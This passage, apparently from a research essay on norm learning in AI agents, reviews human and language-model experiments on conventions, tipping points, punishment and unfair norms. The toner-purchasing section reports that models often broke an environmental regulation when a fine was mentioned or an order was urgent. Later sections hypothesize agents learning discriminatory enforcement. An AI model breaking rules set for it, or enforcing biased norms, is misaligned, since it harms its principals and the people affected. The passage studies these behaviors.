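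A learner can avoid this by allowing for change. If it assumes a 1% chance before each observation that the norm has appeared or disappeared, three violations are enough for it to conclude that the norm has disappeared, however long it has observed the group. But three violations by careless newcomers would have the same effect, so a learner that adapts quickly is also easier to mislead.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that their agents only learn existing norms and then comply with them, whereas people also reason about what a norm is for and adapt it to new circumstances.

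### Tipping points among people

People have to judge when enough others have changed to make changing worthwhile. *Modelling social norms* describes the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of this, in which each person changes once enough others have. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person changes unprompted, a second changes once one person has, a third once two have, and so on until everyone has changed. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first person changes. Two groups with almost identical members can therefore end up with different norms.

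In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, every member and a random partner each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use the same alternative name.

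In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25% of members, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end, compared with between 72% and 100% in the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

Only conduct changed in this experiment. Both names paid the same and partners always earned equal amounts, so a concern for fair outcomes would not have helped anyone choose a name. Centola and colleagues also simulated the game and found that the tipping point depends on how many past interactions people remember. It is about 24% if people respond to their last 12 interactions, as the participants roughly did. It is lower if they remember fewer than five, and stays below 50% even if they remember more than a hundred. The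 researchers stress that the 25% figure does not apply everywhere. People may be emotionally attached to a real convention, although the simulations suggest that this would raise the tipping point only slightly.

### When a norm has outlived its purpose

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied norm change that begins with a change in payoffs, using 1,020 participants in 54 groups. In each round, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, so every group settled on it. Then, at random times, individual members' payoffs changed so that green paid them more, until the whole group would have been better off with green. However, partners who chose different colors paid a penalty. The penalty was larger for a person whose color few others had chosen, so the first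 people to switch lost the most.

The researchers calculated a tipping threshold, the share of the group that has to switch before the others have an incentive to follow:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 · b/p

Here b is what a person gains by choosing their preferred color, and p is the largest possible penalty for a mismatch. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. The model predicts that groups will switch if the threshold is below about 35% and stay with blue if it is higher. The table shows how many of the six groups in each condition switched:

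| Condition | Threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger gain from the preferred color | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Members chose the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Members voted in a poll on which color they preferred | 43% | 5 |
| Members learned what other groups preferred | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 |
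| Faster feedback about others' choices | 43% | 1 |

In the first four conditions, the model correctly predicted the result for 23 of 24 groups. The poll is more informative about expectations, because five groups switched with it and none did in the baseline, even though the payoffs were the same. The poll probably worked by convincing members that the others were ready to act, not by revealing preferences, since everyone already knew how and how fast preferences were changing. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a change in what members thought others approved of.

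When members could choose the penalty, they raised it over time, which kept most groups stuck with blue. Rewarding agents for doing what most others do has much the same effect as raising the penalty, so designers who make this reward strong enough could preserve a norm that every agent would be better off without. For example, if b is 40% of p, doubling p raises the threshold from 30% to 40%, and the model then predicts that the group will not switch.

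Andreoni and colleagues also found that the people who switched early were more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. A designer could build a few such agents. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* models this kind of trap. In the model, agents that always oppose the majority help a population abandon an outdated choice. The population needs only about half as many of these agents as it would need of agents that ignore the majority and follow their own preferences.

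### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with language models. Each population had 24 copies of one model, which met in random pairs and chose from ten letters. A match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The agents could see only their last five interactions and were not told that they belonged to a group. Every population still converged on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

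The models did not choose all letters equally often, even when single agents showed no preference. With only Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 70B began with M about half the time. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, but a bias toward M appeared in the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this, which testing a single agent at the start would not have revealed, built up until populations favored M.

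Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. Centola and colleagues found a threshold of 21% to 25% for people, so the agents' conventions could be much easier or much harder to overturn than those of human groups.

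Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may have recognized a well-known experiment, so the results could reflect descriptions of such games in their training data. Ashery and colleagues respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the agents had to adapt to their partners' choices, and that recognizing a game does not mean playing it from memory. The experiments with committed agents support this reply, because a model repeating a known solution would not be expected to switch from one letter to another. But the game has no conflict of interest and the models are now old, so the exact percentages are unlikely to apply to current systems.

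### What makes language models follow a rule

In the naming game, agents learn about a convention only from what their partners do. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol also varied what models read about disapproval and punishment. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended a supplier of printer toner. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. The researchers ran each condition 25 times per model.

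The wording of the rule had a large effect. When the prompt said that the law "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When it mentioned only that a regulation existed, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 60% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 19%. Under the "requires" wording, mentioning a small and unlikely fine lowered Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers in which parents were late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because the parents saw the fine as a price.

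The reward functions discussed earlier do not predict this result, because in them a fine can only lower the reward for a violation. The result would make sense if mentioning the fine changed the model's interpretation of the norm from "do not do this" to "pay if you are caught".

Information about other people also mattered. The table shows how often Grok, one of the models that varied most, complied when the prompt mentioned the regulation and a small fine:

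| Information added | Compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Local community groups object to uncertified suppliers | 68% |
| Another office was fined for a similar purchase | 92% |
| The order is urgent and certified suppliers are too slow | 0% |

The objections from community groups change approval, while the urgent order changes payoffs. The fine for another office is harder to classify because it is evidence of both disapproval and a real risk of punishment. Across all twelve models, with no fine mentioned, compliance averaged 94% when the prompt included the community's objections and 69% when it included only the regulation. An inconsistency in the paper weakens this comparison. In one place it describes the objections as replacing the regulation, but its account of how the prompts were assembled puts the regulation after the objections. If the prompts included both, they gave the models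 two reasons to comply instead of one.

Compliance fell significantly in only two models when they were told that another office had broken the rule and escaped an audit. Urgency lowered it to 9% or less in every model. In this setting, others' behavior influenced compliance less than the rule's inconvenience did.

The researchers also tested whether a second message would change a model's first recommendation. When they only asked the model to double-check, compliant recommendations stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time and others often became compliant, although GLM tended to do the opposite. In other follow-ups, they mentioned a tight budget, a manager's instruction or the regulation. They never told a model that what other people approved of had changed, so the study does not show whether models adjust when a norm changes partway through.

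### Changes in the middle of a run

Few studies change anything about the group while the agents are running. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) includes a traffic experiment in which learning agents drove through an intersection where north–south traffic was 30% heavier than east–west traffic. After about 25,000 time steps, they had developed a norm that east–west vehicles stop when two vehicles are in conflict. The researchers later reversed the traffic pattern, and the agents adopted the opposite norm within about 6,000 steps, faster than they had learned the first one. However, because the traffic itself had changed, the agents could find the new norm by trial and error without detecting any change in approval.

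In *Normative Modules* (2024), language-model agents harvest fruit in a community where an institution announces which behavior is acceptable. In some versions, the other agents ignore the announcement. Agents with an added component for reasoning about norms were better at recognizing this and following the group instead. They had to notice that the group's behavior differed from what the institution announced, but not that either had changed.

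*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) describes the test closest to the 10-to-5 example. Twelve language-model agents played a public goods game in groups of four. Each agent had 10 tokens per round, and every group member received 0.4 tokens for each token anyone in the group contributed. After every round, the agents privately reported what contribution they considered typical and what they considered socially acceptable. They saw their own reports again when they next decided how much to contribute.

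Both beliefs predicted how much an agent gave next. An agent gave about 0.21 tokens less in the next round for each token its contribution exceeded the amount it considered acceptable, and about 0.17 less for each token above the amount it considered typical. By these estimates, an agent that gave 10 tokens but had come to see 5 as both typical and acceptable would give about 1.9 fewer in the next round. The effect of the acceptable amount differed greatly between models. It was 0.66 for Mistral 7B and close to zero for GPT-4o-mini, which often reported no clear expectation.

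The researchers then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that considered half the usual contribution acceptable. Contributions fell at first, but the newcomers moved toward the group's standard. When they arrived after 20 rounds, the difference had almost disappeared five rounds later. When they arrived after 10 rounds, some of it remained, perhaps because the norm was less established. The newcomers made up a third of the population but failed to change the norm, although a quarter was enough in the study by Centola and colleagues. The two results are not fully comparable, because the minority in that study never gave way, whereas these newcomers could adapt.

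The prompts also told each agent how much weight to put on its own payoff and how much on fairness and the group's well-being. Muralidharan and colleagues varied this weight at random but did not compare agents that put weight on fairness with agents that put weight on norms.

The strongest tests of norm learning kept the norm fixed. Li and colleagues note that NormGym leaves out changing norms, and the debating community that Wynn and colleagues built enforced the same norm throughout. NormGym's models mostly stopped improving their guesses after 50 steps, which suggests they would have trouble with a norm that changed at step 100.

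### An experiment that would compare the two rewards

No published study appears to change a group's norm partway through and test both kinds of agent. A good first test would use the public goods game with 20 tokens. One agent would play with three scripted players, so that the researchers could separately change what these players do and what they approve of. The scripted players would show disapproval with a public mark that takes no tokens from anyone, because a fine would change the payoffs. They would take turns making occasional low contributions, so that the agent could see which amounts receive a mark.

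Once contributions had settled at 10, the researchers would make one of these changes:

- The scripted players approve of 5 but keep giving 10.
- They give 5 but still mark anyone who gives less than 10.
- The return on each token falls from 0.4 to 0.2.
- They begin to approve of 5, and start giving 5 only 100 rounds later.
- One of them gives nothing for 50 rounds while the others mark it, and then goes back to 10.
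- Nothing changes.

The researchers would also run the changes in approval and conduct in the opposite direction, from 5 up to 10. They would test selfish agents, inequity-averse agents and norm-following agents whose estimates are either frozen, learned from marks or learned from conduct. All the agents would see the same contributions, earnings and marks, and use the same learning algorithm. Each design would get the same number of trials to tune its weights, and the final tests would use payoffs not used in tuning.

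The tests would mainly measure how many rounds an agent takes to reach the new level, how many marks it gets, and how much it and its co-players earn compared with a group whose tested agent learns of the change at once. The free-rider condition would also show whether an agent mistakes one violator's behavior for a new norm.

If the agents learn perfectly, the formulas already predict what happens when only approval changes. The gradual change is a better test, especially when the approved amount rises. When the group starts to approve of 10 but still gives 5, an inequity-averse agent should keep giving 5 and get a mark in nearly every round until the others give more. If norm-based rewards help an agent adapt, the agent that learns from marks should switch to 10 within those 100 rounds, even though giving 10 while the others give 5 lowers its payoff from 23 to 20. It should also keep giving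 10 when one player free-rides, while the inequity-averse agent should give less.

If outcome-based preferences are enough, the inequity-averse agents should adapt soon after the others do, and the group should lose little from the delay. They should also do better when the return falls, since the norm-following agents would keep contributing to a fund that wastes their tokens. A third possibility is that the agents learning from marks take more than 100 rounds to update their estimates. They would then adapt no sooner than the inequity-averse agents, and the problem would be how they learn rather than what they value. The NormGym results suggest that this could happen with language models.

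## Evidence that norm-following agents take on harmful norms

An agent rewarded for following norms gets the reward whatever the norm requires. If such rewards help a group keep its good norms, they should also help it keep its bad ones.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that, in their framework for norm-learning agents, a designer can guarantee that a set of norms is stable if the agents believe in it strongly enough and the internal penalty for a violation is high enough. The guarantee does not depend on what the norms require. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms can preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate against whole classes of people. Their agents sometimes planted the berry nobody preferred, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners made up useless rules, but neither result is as serious as a norm that makes some members worse off than they would be without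 it.

### How punishment can sustain almost any rule

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson made a similar argument about people in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, describes their result as a "folk theorem" that punishment can enforce any behavior, even one that lowers people's payoffs.

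Punishment can sustain a rule whether or not the rule does any good. Suppose each of ten people has to burn 1 point per round, and the other nine each take half a point from anyone who refuses. Refusing saves 1 point but loses 4.5, so everyone burns the point. If punishing costs 0.2 points, a person could save a little by obeying the rule and leaving the punishment to others. But if the group also punishes people who fail to punish, that person would lose more than they saved.

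The difficulty is that someone then has to punish those who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, the 1992 model assumes that punishment continues at every level without end, which "seems like a mathematical trick". They show that a finite number of levels is enough if people have a slight tendency to copy the majority. The minimum strength of that tendency is approximately

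m = e · (φ/ρ) · (N · e)^(i − 1)

Here m is the weight people put on copying the majority, with the rest on copying whoever is most successful. The error rate e is how often people fail to do what they intended, φ is the cost of punishing, ρ is the loss to the person punished, N is the size of the group and i is the number of levels of punishment. In a group of 20 with an error rate of 1%, where the punisher loses half as much as the person punished, m is 0.5% with one level of punishment and 0.1% with two. Without punishment, m would have to exceed 50% to sustain cooperation.

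A weak preference for doing what others do is enough because violations are rare once nearly everyone complies. Punishers then seldom have to punish, so this preference outweighs what they lose by punishing.

Henrich and Boyd wanted to explain cooperation, so in their model each cooperator produces a benefit for the group. Cooperators and defectors share that benefit equally, so it cancels out when their payoffs are compared. As long as being punished lowers an individual's payoff more than complying does, the same amount of conformity would sustain a behavior that harms those who comply and benefits nobody.

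*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. Whether a norm evolves in that model depends on whether it requires a sacrifice from the individual, not on whether it benefits the group. The paper's examples of harmful norms range from honor killing to inefficient gift-giving.

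### What limits bad norms in human groups

Fowler disputes the folk theorem because people can often leave a group. In Fowler's model, people can join a shared activity, such as a hunting party, or do something else for a fixed payoff. Punishers can take over the population only if the benefit of cooperating, minus its cost, is greater than the payoff from staying out. If the benefit is 3 points and the cost is 1, people stay as long as they can't get more than 2 elsewhere. People would leave a group whose norm made them give up points for no benefit.

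Being able to leave a group protects people from norms that make everyone worse off, but less so from unfair norms. Everyone who cooperates in Fowler's model gets the same benefit. If a norm favored some members, the rest would still stay as long as they were slightly better off than if they left. Artificial agents may not have this protection at all, since agents in games like Cleanup cannot leave.

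Competition between groups can also eliminate bad norms. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that punishment and conformity let groups settle on different norms, and that the more successful groups then spread theirs. In one of their examples, from southern Sudan, marriage-payment customs helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes than the neighboring Dinka. The Nuer could therefore field larger forces, and they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

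But this process favors norms that help a group win, and these norms may be unfair to the group's own members. It can also be slow. Richerson and colleagues note that cultural evolution may take millennia to reach an equilibrium. A designer could speed it up by running many groups of agents and copying the best, but would first have to decide what counts as best.

### People who enforced a wasteful norm

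In the earlier public goods example, norm-following agents kept contributing even after it had become wasteful. People in a laboratory experiment in Melbourne behaved somewhat similarly. The 232 participants played in groups of four for 20 rounds. They received 30 units per round and could contribute up to 20 of them. In half the groups, they could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The table gives the average contribution per round:

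| Return to each member per unit contributed | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the group breaks even) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 (the group loses a fifth) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. At the lower return, the norm was slightly wasteful. The extra contributions cost each person about 10.8 units over the whole game, less than 2% of the 600 units they received.

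The researchers also asked 115 people to rate possible contributions in the game with a return of 0.2, and rewarded them for matching the most common rating. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. Only 30 raters first saw the record of a real game with punishment, but among them, those who saw more punishment rated contributing nothing as more inappropriate, with a correlation of about 0.67. Punishment may therefore have taught people the norm as well as deterring them from breaking it.

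Concern for fair outcomes could also explain some of the punishment. A person who gives 20 units while another gives nothing ends up 20 units behind, and each unit spent on punishment narrows that gap by 2. The experiment is good evidence that punishment can sustain waste, but it does not show that only norm-followers would punish.

People's enforcement also depends partly on what a norm requires. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* suggests that people don't punish others just for being in a minority. This is compatible with the Melbourne results if people treated contributing as cooperation even when it did no good. An agent that gets a bonus for punishing what its group punishes would have no such preference for rules that look cooperative.

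People sometimes punish cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In evolutionary models where anyone can punish anyone and new strategies appear often, cooperators get punished as much as defectors, and punishment no longer promotes cooperation. An agent that joined such a group and learned its norms by watching who gets punished could learn to punish cooperators too.

### How an enforcement reward could produce discrimination

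Statistical discrimination is judging an individual by a visible trait because the trait correlates with something that matters. Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model could in principle do this, because it classifies each agent from a single image.

Suppose a group has equal numbers of purple and orange agents, whose colors never change. Purple agents free-ride 30% of the time and orange agents 10%, and other agents punish every case they see. The image shows an agent's color but not what it has just done. In 100 encounters with each color, purple agents are punished 30 times and orange agents 10 times. Purple agents therefore account for 75% of the punishments but only 44% of the decisions not to punish. Because training gives punishments and decisions not to punish the same total weight, the classifier predicts disapproval in every encounter with a purple agent, including the 70%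 in which the agent did nothing wrong.

Biased enforcement would have the same effect even if the two colors behaved identically. If both colors free-rode 20% of the time but other agents overlooked half of the orange cases, purple agents would account for 67% of the punishments and 47% of the decisions not to punish. With the bonuses used in Allelopathic Harvest, an agent would then gain 0.2 for punishing any purple agent and lose 0.4 for punishing an orange free-rider. Purple agents would have little reason to work, since working would not protect them from punishment. Their free-riding would then make the classifier look accurate.

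This is a prediction that the researchers did not observe. Their agents' colors showed recent behavior, which helped the classifier distinguish free-riders from other agents. Agents with a preference over payoffs could still discriminate, because any learning agent may use color to guess which partners will exploit it. But they would not receive a bonus for punishing partners based on that guess.

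An agent can also learn an unfair version of a fair norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, for example, ended up only about 40% sure that farmers had to pay their cleaner. If breaking a norm carried an internal penalty of 2 points and each payment were an apple worth 1 point, such an agent would expect to lose 0.8 points by not paying and 1 point by paying, so it would keep the apple and leave the cleaner unpaid.

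The language model studies described earlier mostly used arbitrary rather than unfair norms, so they do not show whether models would refuse a harmful one. Two results still give some reason for concern. In the naming game, groups of models developed biases that single models did not show at the start. In the toner-purchasing test, objections from community groups made one model far more likely to follow the environmental rule. A model that responds this strongly to local disapproval might also reject a supplier if the community objected to its owners' ethnicity, but the test did not include such a case.

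### A norm that gives one subgroup all the work

The earlier public goods game can show how agents with different rewards would respond to an unfair norm. Two purple and two orange agents each have 20 hours. An hour of picking apples earns the agent 1 point, while an hour of cleaning the river earns each of the four agents 0.4 points. The norm is that each purple agent cleans for 10 hours and orange agents don't clean.

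| Arrangement | Each purple agent | Each orange agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Purple agents clean for 10 hours each | 18 | 28 | 92 |
| Everyone cleans for 5 hours | 23 | 23 | 92 |

The norm benefits the group as a whole, but purple agents would be better off if nobody cleaned. Sharing the work equally would give the same total.

Suppose first that an agent cares about its own payoff and loses 1 point for every hour it departs from the norm. A purple agent gains only 0.6 points by skipping an hour, so it cleans for the full 10 hours. An orange agent has no reason to clean. A group of such agents would keep the norm going without punishing one another.

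An inequity-averse agent with an α and β of 0.7 behaves differently if it is purple. Skipping an hour gains it 0.6 points and brings it an hour closer to the two orange agents, but puts it an hour ahead of the other purple agent. Its utility rises by

0.6 + (2/3) · 0.7 − (1/3) · 0.7 = 0.83

It therefore stops cleaning. The other purple agent, if it has the same reward, stops too, and everyone ends up with 20 points.

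Inequity aversion does not make the orange agents share the work. An orange agent that cleaned for an hour would lose 0.6 points and fall behind the other orange agent, and the benefit of narrowing its lead over the purple agents would not make up for this. If α is at least as large as β and β is below 1, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, an orange agent never starts cleaning while the others follow the norm.

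An altruistic agent with a social value orientation of 60° would ignore the norm and clean for all 20 hours. If all four agents had this orientation, each would earn 32 points. But if only the exploited purple agents had it, the orange agents would earn 36 points each and the purple agents 16, even less than they earn under the norm.

A designer could combine inequity aversion with a penalty of k for each hour short of the norm. While the others follow the norm, a purple agent breaks it if

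k < 0.6 + (2α − β)/3

With α and β both at 0.7, a purple agent refuses to clean when k is below 0.83. If k is 1 and β stays at 0.7, it refuses when α is above 0.95. If the other purple agent stops cleaning, the first is behind all three co-players and keeps cleaning only if k is above 1.3.

The table shows what a purple agent with an α and β of 0.7 would do under the unfair norm and two fair ones:

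| Penalty per hour (k) | Purple agents must clean for 10 hours, and the others comply | Everyone must clean for 5 hours, and the others comply | Everyone must clean for 10 hours, but the others still clean for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Refuses | Cleans for 5 | Cleans for 5 |
| 1.0 | Cleans for 10 | Cleans for 5 | Cleans for 5 |
| 1.5 | Cleans for 10 | Cleans for 5 | Cleans for 10 |

A combined reward can therefore be a safeguard against unfair norms. With k = 0.7, the agent follows a fair norm that the others follow and refuses the unfair one, but it also refuses to move first when the group adopts a more demanding fair norm. It moves first only if k is above 0.6 + α, which is always higher than the level at which it accepts the unfair norm, so no choice of weights in this game makes the agent both refuse the unfair norm and move first to the better one.

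The designer could avoid this by removing the penalty for breaking any norm that leaves someone worse off than if nobody cleaned. The unfair norm fails this test because purple agents get 18 points instead of 20. The agent could then have a k of 1.5 for the norms that pass. But if an hour of cleaning earned everyone 0.6 points, purple agents would get 22 under the unfair norm and orange agents 32, so the norm would pass. The test rules out norms that make anyone worse off, but it allows a great deal of inequality. It also requires the agent to know what everyone would earn without the norm, which is much harder outside a small game.

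Neither version protects an agent from punishment by others. If orange agents fined a purple agent heavily enough for refusing to clean, it would start cleaning again whatever its internal reward.

### Objections to overriding the group

Rewards for fair outcomes can also do harm. In the version of the game where cleaning earns everyone 0.6 points, inequity-averse purple agents still refuse to work, which lowers their own payoffs from 22 to 20 and the orange agents' from 32 to 20. Philosophers call this leveling down, because it makes people more equal without making any of them better off. Envy can do even more damage, as the losses from fighting in Harvest showed. A designer therefore can't make agents safe just by rewarding equality instead of norm-following. Even so, the norm-following agents would have kept the unfair arrangement going.

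It is also debatable whether an agent should override its group. The purple agents may have agreed to clean because the orange agents guard the field at night, and the payoffs might not reflect that work. An inequity-averse agent would refuse anyway, because its designer decided in advance which inequalities matter. A developer that supplied agents to many communities would impose that decision on all of them.

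Designers who defer to the group still have influence, because they decide how to measure what the group approves. In the Classifier Norm Model, for instance, purple agents who resent the norm but are afraid to punish anyone would count as supporting it. The objection is strongest when everyone affected can safely express disagreement, and much weaker when the people a norm harms have to keep quiet.

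A more ambitious answer is for agents to reason about a norm's purpose, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that people do. An agent might work out that the cleaning norm is meant to get 20 hours of cleaning done, and propose that everyone do five hours. Neither a penalty for violations nor inequity aversion is enough by itself to lead an agent to this solution.

But some norms have bad purposes. If the norm's real purpose were to keep orange agents comfortable at the purple agents' expense, an agent that understood this could serve that purpose more effectively. The agent would need some standard for judging whether a purpose is good, so this proposal implies that a reward for compliance is not enough. Understanding a norm's effects also doesn't guarantee that an agent will reject it. The raters in the Melbourne study had to pass a quiz on the rules of the game, and most of them still considered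 it wrong to contribute nothing.
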